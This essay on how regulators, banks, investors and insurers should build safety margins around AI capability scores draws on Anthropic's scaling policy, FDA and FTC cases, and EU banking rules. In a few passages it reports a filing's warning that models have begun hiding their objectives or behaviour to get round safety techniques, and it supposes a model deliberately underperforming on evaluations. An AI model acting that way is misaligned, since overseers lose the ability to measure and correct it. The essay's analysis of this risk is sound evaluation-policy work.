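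The current version still uses numbers, but to define a threshold instead of a margin. Anthropic will consider a model to have reached the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The company has revised this definition twice since February and says it has been hard to apply. It also says that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure might be sensible. Adopting them would in effect bring back a buffer.

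GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility.

The measurement problem was real, but it explains only part of the change. If Anthropic didn't know whether the right buffer was four or ten, it could have chosen ten or kept the 2025 default, which didn't require estimating the distance. Its other reasons included slow government action and the possibility that one company couldn't provide the higher-level safeguards alone. Those are reasons to doubt that it could keep its promise, whatever the size of the margin.

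### How Anthropic decided about Claude Opus 4.6

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to apply the default to the model whose time horizon METR had found hard to measure. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. As a short cut, the policy let Anthropic rule the threshold out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

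METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take human experts about 12 hours with 50% success, and tasks that take them about 1 hour 10 minutes with 80% success. Whether the model could do a 12-hour task therefore depended on how often it had to succeed. A margin for sampling noise would not have resolved this, because the two estimates measure different things.

Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments more subjective than it would like. It had said something similar about Claude Opus 4.5, when it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 with the decision.

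For a model over the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify in writing the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The sabotage report addressed similar questions. The uncertainty therefore changed what Anthropic wrote about the model, but not its decision on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful result, and more informative than a bare pass. It also exposed a weakness in the default. Anthropic had to treat the model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, but its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had. There is little difference between finding this "increasingly difficult" to show and being "unable" to show it, and a company under pressure to release a model will naturally prefer the first description.

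### Performance rules

When a company claims that a system works, the cautious adjustment is to lower the system's measured score, and a regulator usually has results it can count. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, and 819 of them had results that could be fully analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues, who reported the trial in 2018, had set goals in advance for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the program detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears).

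| | Goal | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 82.0% to 91.3% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 86.9% to 91.7% |

The whole interval for specificity is above the goal. The point estimate for sensitivity is also above its goal, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is 83.0%. The program would have needed to detect 177 of the 198 patients, four more than it did, for that bound to reach 85%.

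The same trial therefore meets a goal of 85% if the goal applies to the point estimate, but misses it if the goal applies to the lower bound. A rule of "at least 85%" is incomplete unless it specifies which figure must reach 85%. This does not mean the authorisation was a mistake, since a regulator can build in a margin by setting the goal higher than the performance patients need.

Fixing the goals beforehand also stopped the developer from deciding, after seeing the results, that 80% was good enough.

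The FDA doesn't use 85% for every AI device. Doing so would make little sense, because missing a cancer is worse than missing a mild skin complaint. Under its guidance on devices that change after approval, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer proposes which changes it will make, how it will test them and what results they must reach. Once the agency accepts this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A draft guideline from January 2025 on AI devices more generally recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals. Officials thus use judgement to set the numbers for each device, and the manufacturer must then meet them.

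Advertising law works differently. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, about the same as chance. According to the FTC, Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing.

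A customer who took ten points off the advertised figure would still have expected 88% accuracy. The 45-point gap arose mainly because the detector's claimed accuracy didn't apply to the kind of text its customers had, so any margin for chance would have been far too small to cover it.

The FTC's order, finalized in August 2025, contains no accuracy figure or margin. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work without competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

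A numerical rule might well have missed the problem. If the law had required companies to advertise scores five points below their test results, a company could have tested its detector on academic essays, subtracted five points and complied. The FTC's broader standard lets it ask whether the evidence fits the claim. But the FTC acted only after customers had been misled, and an honest competitor can't tell from the order how much evidence would satisfy the agency.

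### What a rule can usefully fix

Fixed margins let developers plan. They also make it harder to argue for a release that everyone at the company wants, because a margin agreed a year earlier doesn't depend on who is making the decision. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies a fixed margin to risk itself. It tentatively suggests that companies set the threshold for one level of safeguards a hundred times lower than the threshold for the next. If the higher threshold were a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of disaster without safeguards, the lower one would be 1 in a million. Even a risk estimate 50 times too low would then trigger the first set of safeguards well before the true risk reached the higher threshold.

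Nobody can convert a score of 78% on laboratory questions into a risk of one in a million. Someone has to estimate the risk, and that estimate requires all the judgement that the fixed margin was supposed to exclude.

A fixed margin in points gives a developer a reason to elicit a model's capabilities badly. If the threshold were 80% and the margin ten points, GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold would become 72.7% and pass as safe, although the model reached 99.9% with the adapted scaffold. Defenders of fixed margins can reply that the rule should also set the standard of elicitation, as the EU's Code does in words, or that an outside team should do the eliciting. This is a good reply, but applying a standard like "state of the art" takes judgement.

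A rule can also fix a formula instead of a number. Suppose the one-sided upper bound has to stay below 80%. A model that scored 78% on 200 questions would have a bound of 82.8% and fail. If it scored 78% again on 2,000 questions, the bound would be 79.5% and it would pass. Under a flat ten-point margin, the longer test would not change the result. The formula gives developers a reason to collect better evidence and leaves little to argue about, though it covers only sampling noise.

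Case-by-case judgement is most useful when there is evidence that no formula anticipated. Google DeepMind's framework gives a good example. For most dangers, the company assumes that others may try harder than its evaluators to draw out a model's abilities. It doesn't assume this for AI research, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into drawing out those abilities than it does. It can therefore also assess a model's research abilities by how much its models have sped up its own research. A fixed margin for elicitation would ignore this evidence, which may be better than any test.

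But people who can use any evidence can also pick the evidence that suits them. A company will look harder for reasons why an alarming score is too high than for reasons why a reassuring one is too low. One remedy is to set a minimum margin by rule and let the assessor add to it but not reduce it, much as bank supervisors can demand more capital than the legal minimum. Anyone who wanted a smaller margin would have to convince an outsider.

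That remedy is more burdensome in some cases than in others. Anthropic found that it could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, so a false alarm did little harm and a precautionary reading was easy to accept. It expects that higher levels may be different. Where the prescribed response is to halt development, a generous minimum margin would stop many harmless models, and companies would contest every decision. Companies have so far used their discretion cautiously partly because the burden was light, so their record is weak evidence of how they will use it when the burden is heavy.

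For performance claims, regulators can usually set a fixed margin, because they can sample the patients or documents that the claim is about. They should say whether the margin applies to the point estimate or the lower bound, and check that the sample matches the claim. For dangerous capabilities, the distance to the threshold is too uncertain for a fixed margin to be of much use yet. Regulators can still fix the date of the next test, the standard of elicitation, and what happens if the developer can't show that its model is below the threshold.

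Anthropic's 2025 policy had most of these features, but no one outside the company decided whether it had made its case. The policy was also voluntary, so the company could replace it nine months later. In Europe, the Commission could use its new powers to judge such cases and make the requirements binding, if it chose to count a case as failed when the company hadn't proven it.

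## Whether investors, banks and insurers should apply a numerical discount

Investors, banks and insurers that rely on an AI model usually lose money if it does worse than its score suggests, so for them the cautious choice is to adjust the score downward. But an insurer that covers companies against cyberattacks, for example, loses money if attackers' models hack better than the tests show, so it should adjust hacking scores upward.

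European Union rules already require banks to put a number on the uncertainty in their estimates of loan risk and asset values. These rules don't cover AI benchmarks, so they apply to capability scores only by analogy.

### The margin on estimates of default and loss

A bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses on its loans. With its supervisor's permission, it can use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. If those estimates are too low, the bank holds too little capital. Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation therefore requires banks to add a margin of conservatism "related to the expected range of estimation errors". The margin must be larger when the data or methods are less satisfactory.

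The European Banking Authority explains how to calculate the margin in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (PD is probability of default and LGD is loss given default). A bank first corrects its estimate for known biases, which can raise or lower it. It then adds three margins: one for flaws in data and methods (category A), one for changes such as looser lending standards (category B), and one for general estimation error, including sampling noise (category C). Margins A and B can't be negative, and C must be above zero.

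This has the same form as an adjusted capability score, but the sign of the margin is fixed because the regulator has already decided that underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it.

Suppose 40 of a bank's 2,000 borrowers defaulted in a year, a rate of 2.0%. The bank then finds that its records missed four defaults, which raises its best estimate to 2.2%. It adds 0.1 points for other gaps in the records and 0.2 points because it has since relaxed its lending standards. If defaults are unrelated, the standard error is 0.33 points, and a one-sided 90% margin is 1.28 times that, or 0.42 points. The final estimate is

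$$2.2\% + 0.1\% + 0.2\% + 0.42\% = 2.92\%$$

The guidelines don't specify how many standard errors category C should cover. The bank would report 2.83% with a margin of one standard error and 3.04% with a 95% margin. In a discussion paper on simplifying the rules, EBA (2026) reports that banks' methods for category C vary so much that their results are hard to compare, and that it is considering standardising the methods. It adds that they can give odd or excessively cautious results for loans that rarely default. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a model completes none of 30 dangerous tasks.

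Adding the three margins gives 0.72 points, a strict total that protects the bank even if all three errors go the wrong way at once. If the errors were independent and each margin had the same confidence level, the usual method would be to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.48 points.

Even with a margin added to its estimated default rate, a bank may not have enough capital as often as the regulator intends. *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, corrects the capital formula itself so that defaults exceed the estimated extreme level only as often as intended. Someone setting a margin on an AI score could likewise start with the final mistake they want to avoid, then work out what margin that requires.

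### Valuing assets at 90% confidence

Banks also own bonds, derivatives and other assets whose market value is uncertain. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016), a bank must estimate a price at which it is "90 % confident" it could sell the asset, if not for more. It then deducts from its capital the difference between this prudent value and the value in its accounts. The regulation was still in use in April 2026, when the EBA's *Instructions for Reporting on Own Funds and Own Funds Requirements* (2026) referred to it.

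Suppose a bank paid €9 million for a bond that its accounts now value at €10 million. If the plausible sale prices follow a bell curve around €10 million with a standard deviation of €200,000, the bank can be 90% confident of getting at least

$$10{,}000{,}000 - 1.28 \times 200{,}000 = 9{,}744{,}000$$

The adjustment is €256,000, before the regulation's formulas for combining many positions.

The regulation also contains two fixed margins. A bank with less than €15 billion of such assets and liabilities can deduct 0.1% of their total value. A larger bank that can't apply the standard method to a position must use a fall-back, which for a bond means deducting all the unrealised profit plus a quarter of the rest of the bond's value.

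| Method | Adjustment to the €10 million bond | Prudent value |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 0.1% for smaller banks | €10,000 | €9.99 million |
| 90% confidence | €256,000 | €9.74 million |
| Fall-back | €3.25 million | €6.75 million |

The fall-back adjustment is almost 13 times as large as the one based on data, so a bank has a strong reason to find any available evidence about the price. The flat 0.1% gives a bank no such incentive, but a small bank can calculate it at almost no cost.

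Banks must also allow for the chance that their valuation model is wrong. Where possible, they value the asset with several reasonable models and choose a point in the resulting range that gives 90% confidence. Otherwise, they use expert judgement. Once a year, they must check that the experts' margins are prudent by applying the same judgement to assets for which the calculation is possible and comparing the results.

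This is the closest parallel to the dispute over time horizons. Reasonable analyses put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours, so an investor who followed the banks' approach would use a figure near 5. But a few alternative analyses aren't enough to locate the 90% point. A bank can also test whether its valuations were prudent by selling some of its bonds, whereas an investor can't test a time horizon this way because time horizons aren't traded.

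### What supervisors ask of banks that use AI models

In April 2026, US supervisors replaced their main guidance on banks' models, which banks had followed since 2011. They also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice and isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

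The guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It therefore covers a machine-learning model that predicts defaults but not a language model that drafts credit reports. Banks are supposed to use their own risk-management practices to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies were planning in April to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

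For the models it covers, the guidance favours testing over a standard deduction. Banks compare a model's output with what later happened, and experts with enough independence and standing challenge its assumptions. A bank that buys a model should understand how the vendor built it and keep checking that it suits the bank's purpose. If the model's performance worsens, the bank may adjust the output, recalibrate the model or rebuild it, but the guidance gives no standard size for an adjustment.

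Britain and Canada have taken a similar approach. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published principles for model risk in 2023 that took effect in May 2024. They allow banks to adjust a model's output when the model doesn't fully reflect a risk, and call for independent review of the adjustments. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued a revised guideline in September 2025 that explicitly covers AI and applies to insurers as well as banks. It takes effect in May 2027.

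None of these EU, US, British or Canadian documents prescribes a numerical discount for an AI benchmark score. A bank that takes ten points off a vendor's score is making its own choice, and would still have to show that the model works for the job.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Companies that sell shares to the public usually describe uncertainty in words. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned Nasdaq listing, is the most prominent recent example from an AI developer. A notice on its cover warns that the information is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Investors therefore can't treat a capability claim as verified just because it appears in an official filing.

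*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing contains few concrete product figures. One is that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by "approximately 40%" compared with Claude Opus 5. The filing's sentence has no qualification other than "approximately", gives no range and doesn't identify the tasks.

An investor would learn more by asking what happens when the model fails than by taking a few points off the 40%. Suppose the older model cost $10 per task and the new one costs $6, and that staff spend $20 fixing each failure. If both models failed on 10% of tasks, the total cost per task would fall from $12 to $8, a saving of 33%. If the new model failed on 15%, its total cost would be $9 and the saving would be 25%. The saving depends on how often the new model fails, so an investor can't estimate it by applying a standard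 discount.

The filing's other well-known figure is that Claude writes 90% of its own code, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put in its headline. This figure measures how much work Anthropic gives the model, not how often the model succeeds, and subtracting a margin wouldn't change that.

The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They include fabricated outputs, which Rijo notes are a familiar problem for customers who hand work to AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned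 they are "may decline as a result".

That warning would be hard to express as a percentage. If a model can hide its behaviour from its developer, past tests don't show how large the error might be, so a precise discount would imply knowledge that nobody has. But investors can't put 69,800 words of text into a valuation either, and a long list of possible problems is of limited use without some indication of which are likely and how much they would cost.

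### Which capability claims a court can test

Disclosure works better when a false claim has consequences. In the United States, a company is generally liable for a materially false claim in the registration statement for a share offering, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. But the claim has to be specific enough to be false. Courts call vague promotional language "puffery" and won't let shareholders sue over it.

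Shareholder suits over companies' AI claims have had different outcomes. In 2023 a federal court in Ohio let part of a suit go ahead against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. The disputed statements included claims that its model had an advantage over traditional credit scores. The ruling didn't establish that Upstart's claims were false, only that shareholders could try to prove it. In August 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a suit accusing GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, of overstating what its AI features could do and how much demand they would create. Loan results can confirm or refute a comparison like Upstart's, but a claim that AI will make a product better is much harder to refute.

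Narrowing a claim to what the test measured gives investors a remedy if the company made the score up. If the company claims that a model correctly answered 78% of 200 written questions, with one attempt at each, anyone with the records can check by counting the answers. A broader claim that the model "has expert laboratory skills" would probably be hard to test in court.

Companies have a reason to stay vague, because a developer that publishes an exact score with its test conditions takes on more legal risk than one that calls its model powerful. Consumer-protection cases such as the FTC's against Workado do little to offset this, because they too arise mostly when a company has published a number. Stock exchanges or large investors could reduce the problem by insisting that companies report the test conditions and an uncertainty interval whenever they cite a benchmark.

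### How an insurer can price a guarantee

An insurer has to turn its doubts about a model into a number because it has to quote a price. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that can pay out when a model does worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Because the baseline is Armilla's own assessment, an inflated public benchmark score doesn't raise the level of performance it insures.

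A simplified calculation shows how uncertainty becomes a price. Suppose a model got 78% on 200 of the customer's own jobs, and the insurer promises to pay $1 million if its accuracy on the next 1,000 jobs falls below a guaranteed level. The insurer faces two kinds of chance error. The test gives a standard error of 2.93 points for the model's true accuracy, and luck in the next 1,000 jobs adds 1.31 points. Together they give

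$$\sqrt{2.93^2 + 1.31^2} \approx 3.21 \text{ points}$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of accuracy below 75% is about 17.5%, so the average payout is $175,000. The premium would have to be higher to cover costs and profit.

| Guaranteed accuracy | Average payout after a test on 200 jobs | Average payout after a test on 2,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | $378,000 | $267,000 |
| 75% | $175,000 | $31,000 |
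| 73% | $60,000 | $1,000 |

If the model gets 78% again on the longer test, the average payout on a 75% guarantee falls by more than $140,000. The vendor can compare that saving with the cost of 1,800 more test jobs.

The calculation leaves out much of what makes AI hard to insure. The customer's jobs may change, or the developer may update the model. Many customers may also use the same model, so they could all be affected by the same error. Suppose an insurer sold the 75% guarantee to 100 customers after one test. About one customer would claim if the model's true accuracy were 78%, but about 92 would if it were 73%. Selling more policies protects a fire insurer because houses in different towns rarely burn down at the same time, but it gives much less protection against an error in a shared model.

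Anthropic warns in its filing, as Nolan reports, that losses from a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, has the capacity to cover. An insurer can reduce part of this risk by capping its payout or limiting how many customers it covers for one model, but taking a few more points off the model's score would do little to help.

### The case for a standard discount

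A standard discount, like the fixed margins that regulators might set, would be easy to apply and hard to negotiate down. It would also make lenders' figures comparable, whereas banks' category C margins still aren't comparable after years of detailed guidelines.

A severe discount could also discourage companies from relying on unsupported scores. Following the fall-back for assets, a lender might ignore any benchmark result without an interval or a description of the scaffold, and give reasonable credit to results from a fresh test. The developer would then have to pay for the test or accept worse terms. This seems the best argument for a fixed number, since the number doesn't need to be accurate to change the developer's behaviour.

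The main argument against a numerical discount is that nobody has the data to set one. Banks can compare their past estimates with decades of defaults, but lenders have no similar record of AI scores and the commercial results that followed. A lender might start with the corrected laboratory score of 80% and subtract the one-sided 95% margin for sampling noise, leaving 75.3%. It might then subtract three points for possible contamination and two because the developer has updated the model since the test, leaving 70.3%. The last two deductions are guesses, but combining them into one figure makes them look as well founded as the first, which comes from a formula.

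No single discount would fit every model, since the gaps on ARC-AGI-3 differed widely between models. A discount for leaked questions would also be wrong for a model tested on private questions.

A flat discount may not change which company an investor chooses. In mid-2026, PitchBook (2026) rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive advantage highly, partly because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Taking 10% off both scores would only narrow the lead from 10.6 points to 9.5. Sampling noise wouldn't explain the lead, because each score on a 700-task test would have a standard error of less than two points. A difference in how well the two models were elicited might explain it, and running both with several scaffolds would test this.

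PitchBook argued that Anthropic's real advantage lay in its coding product, Claude Code, which brought in $2.5 billion a year and was built into customers' systems. If that is right, an investor should spend more time assessing whether customers will stay than deciding how much to discount its benchmark scores.

Excessive caution also does harm. The EBA notes that requiring banks to hold too much capital can reduce lending to the rest of the economy by more than the extra stability is worth. A lender that discounts every AI score heavily will turn down sound companies along with weak ones, and may lend instead to businesses whose risks are just as large but less visible.

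The most serious danger is that analysts will apply the discount instead of examining the test. An analyst who has subtracted ten points may think they have dealt with the uncertainty and never look at the questions. The 2011 US guidance warned banks about this, noting that choosing an extreme point on a distribution isn't conservative if the distribution itself is wrong, and that conservatism can discourage a bank from improving its model. The EBA guidelines likewise forbid banks to use a margin instead of fixing the cause of an error. Banks must have a plan to fix each flaw, and can reduce the A and B margins as they do so.

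Financial firms could borrow that part of the system without claiming to know the right discount. They could use a common formula for sampling noise, as the EBA is considering for category C. They would tie any further deduction to a specific flaw and remove it once someone fixes the flaw or shows that it doesn't matter. In the lender's case, the lender would drop the three points for contamination after a test on fresh questions, and the two for the update after a retest of the current model. If the deductions grew to 20 or 30 points, the lender should stop using the score and ask for a better test.

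## Whether caution belongs in the score or in the decision

If an AI developer takes three points off a score for possible contamination before publishing it, a lender that doesn't know this may take off another three. To avoid adjusting twice, people have to agree on who applies the caution. Some want evaluators to publish cautious scores, because evaluators know a test's weaknesses best. Others want evaluators to publish an unadjusted estimate with its full uncertainty, and leave the caution to whoever bears the consequences of an error.

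### How unequal costs set the margin

Suppose someone has to act on a single figure $q$ when the true score is $\theta$. Each point by which $q$ is too low costs $a$, and each point by which it is too high costs $b$. If $f$ is the probability distribution of the true score given the test, the expected cost is

$$C(q) = a\int_q^{\infty}(\theta-q)f(\theta)\,d\theta + b\int_{-\infty}^{q}(q-\theta)f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

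Raising $q$ slightly saves $a$ per point if the true score is higher than $q$, and costs $b$ per point if it is lower. With $F(q)$ as the probability that the true score is at or below $q$, the expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

$$a\,(1-F(q)) = b\,F(q) \quad\text{so}\quad F(q) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The best figure to act on is therefore the $a/(a+b)$ quantile. When underestimates and overestimates are equally harmful, this is the median, so there is no margin. For the model that scored 78% on 200 questions, a regulator for whom underestimates are nine times as harmful as overestimates should use the 90% quantile, 81.8%. A buyer for whom overestimates are nine times as harmful should use the 10% quantile, 74.2%.

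Under this rule, a one-sided 95% bound suits someone whose worse mistake does 19 times as much harm as the other, and a 99% bound suits a ratio of 99 to one. People usually choose these levels by convention, without estimating the harm from either mistake.

A yes-or-no decision works in much the same way. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act when the probability of danger is above 10%. The probability that this model's true score reaches 80% is about 25%, so the regulator should act. This holds even if missing the danger is only a little over three times as bad as a false alarm.

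All this favours leaving the caution to the person who decides. An evaluator doesn't know how an error would affect each reader, and no single figure suits both the buyer and the regulator. If the evaluator published only the 81.8%, the buyer might think the model met the 80% requirement. The buyer and the regulator can each work out the right figure from the 78% and its standard error.

But the rule is only as reliable as the distribution it uses, and this one covers only sampling noise. The rule also assumes that each extra point of error adds the same amount of harm. If large underestimates are disproportionately harmful, the regulator needs a larger margin.

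### How margins pile up

Suppose a score has three independent errors, from sampling, elicitation and grading, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. A one-sided 95% margin for one of them is 1.645 × 5, or 8.2 points. An evaluator who covers each error separately adds 24.7 points in total. But independent errors partly cancel, as with the bank's three margins, and their combined standard deviation is

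$$\sqrt{5^2+5^2+5^2} \approx 8.7$$

so a margin of 14.2 points covers the total error with 95% confidence.

The 24.7-point margin gives about 99.8% confidence. Under the quantile rule, it suits an evaluator who considers underestimates roughly 450 times as bad as overestimates. An evaluator who meant to be 95% sure would have adopted that ratio without noticing.

Correlated errors change the answer. If each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the combined standard deviation is $5\sqrt{3+6\rho}$.

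| Correlation between errors | Combined standard deviation (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 8.7 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 24.7 |

Adding the margins for separate errors is right only when the errors are perfectly correlated. Errors that share a cause are likely to have some positive correlation, as when a rushed team uses a clumsy scaffold, allows too few attempts and sets a short time limit. Improvements can also overlap. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 hardly depended on reasoning effort once the model had the adapted scaffold, so separate margins for scaffold and effort would have counted some of the same gain twice.

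Margins can also add up when different people each apply one. Suppose an evaluator adds 4.8 points to the 78% to reach the 95% bound, but doesn't say so. A regulator who then adds another 4.8 points gets 87.6%, which is more cautious than either of them intended. That figure would suit a case where underestimating the capability is about 2,000 times as bad as overestimating it.

### The case against cautious estimates

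American regulators had this argument in the 1980s over chemicals that might cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency gave its officials a "plausible upper bound" on each risk instead of a best estimate. *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 paper by the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser, argued that this practice distorted regulation and might even increase the total risk to the public.

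The agency's staff tended to choose the cautious assumption at each step. They used data from the most sensitive animals tested, often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and based some estimates on a person who spent a whole life at the most polluted spot. Each choice might be defensible alone, but the effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the staff set each at twice its expected value, the result is $2^5 = 32$ times the expected risk.

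Exaggerating risks unevenly does more damage than exaggerating them all equally. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the agency overestimates A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and the agency will control the less dangerous chemical.

Nichols and Zeckhauser found this imbalance in the debate over a 1985 rule that cut lead in petrol. The EPA's lead estimate covered only effects documented near current exposure levels, and its figure for heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Critics feared that benzene would increase as lead fell, and the EPA extrapolated its benzene estimate from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. The mismatch did no harm, because even the cautious benzene estimate was fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations, while the lead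 rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. If the two figures had been closer, the mismatch might have kept lead in petrol.

A list of AI models ranked by cautious score could mislead in the same way. If a well-tested model scored 78% with a margin of 3 points, and a poorly tested one scored 70% with a margin of 15, the second would appear more dangerous. Its higher rank would be a good reason to test it again, but weak evidence that it is more capable.

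Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report several estimates with the probability of each, and policymakers to act on the expected value. If a risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is almost twice the most likely figure but about a fifth of the cautious one. If the public dreads cancer more than other causes of death, they argued, policymakers should give more weight to each cancer death prevented, without changing the risk estimate.

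This advice needs some care when applied to capability scores, because expected score and expected harm are different quantities. A regulator who compared the expected score of 78% with the threshold of 80% would do nothing, ignoring a one in four chance that the model was dangerous. To calculate the expected harm, the regulator needs the whole distribution. The quantile rule also uses the distribution in this way, since it minimises an expected loss.

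### The case for cautious defaults

The strongest reply came from Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. Finkel belonged to a National Research Council committee that was advising the EPA and could not agree on the matter. Finkel wanted the agency to adopt the most cautious of the plausible scientific theories as its default, and to replace it only when persuasive evidence had convinced scientists in general.

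Finkel's best argument is that only the assessor can find out what a cautious decision would involve. An official who has only a central estimate doesn't know how bad things could plausibly be, so a standard margin will be far too large for some risks and far too small for others.

An evaluator who has read the transcripts may know that a model failed because it ran out of memory, but a regulator who sees only a score of 78% and an interval cannot tell. If evaluators omit the elicitation gap from their reports because it is hard to quantify, their supposedly unadjusted estimates will be too low.

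Finkel also denied that central estimates are neutral. The most likely value has the best chance of being right, but choosing it ignores the size and direction of errors. The median is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the mean also accounts for the size of each error. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgement about which errors matter.

The reply to the charge of compounding is that a figure that looks extreme may be close to the expected value, because many risks have a long upper tail that pulls the mean far above the median. Finkel's earlier article, *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, gave the example of radon in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, where the average level was about 10 picocuries per litre but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded it. When an estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and the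 90% quantile is 19 times.

That doesn't refute the factor of 32, which already starts from expected values, but it casts doubt on whether the agency's figures were so far above those values. It gives little support to cautious AI scores. If the 95% interval for a time horizon extends a factor of two in each direction and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is only 6% above the median, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is 79% above the median.

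A rebuttal in the same volume, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, accepted cautious defaults as a starting point but objected to using caution as the test for replacing them. It also warned that if a report contains a single cautious number, the people who choose the assumptions in effect decide the policy.

Both sides used the example of a trip to the airport. Finkel pointed out that a sensible traveller would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late, and so wants a cautious estimate of the journey time. According to the rebuttal, the traveller would rather know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour. Someone who must not miss the flight can then leave earlier than someone who can easily catch the next one.

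Finkel replied that assessors should report full distributions, and that the defaults were for choosing between theories that nobody could sensibly average. AI evaluators face such a choice when they suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose. Suppose the true score is 78% if the model is trying and 95% if it isn't, and evaluators put the chance that it isn't trying at 20%. The average, 81.4%, describes neither case, and both sides of the 1994 dispute would have rejected it as a summary. Under the rebuttal's approach, evaluators would report both scores with their probabilities. Under Finkel's, they would use 95% as the default until they had persuasive evidence that the model was trying.

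Reporting both seems better when the reader can use probabilities. A default is still useful when nobody can justify the 20%, or when there has to be a rule for what happens while the evaluators investigate.

Some philosophers go further than Finkel and argue that assessors have a moral duty to weigh the consequences of error whenever they choose a method. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that they treat risk assessment as a series of hypothesis tests, which is a poor description of it. An evaluator who reports a 25% probability that the model reached the threshold doesn't have to declare whether it did. But evaluators still have to decide which prompts and failed runs to count, and they should publish those decisions because some can change the result more than the margin does.

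### What each kind of adjustment rewards

Finkel distinguished the level of caution from its amount. The level is the chosen quantile, and the amount is the distance between that quantile and the central estimate. An agency can keep the level fixed while better evidence reduces the amount.

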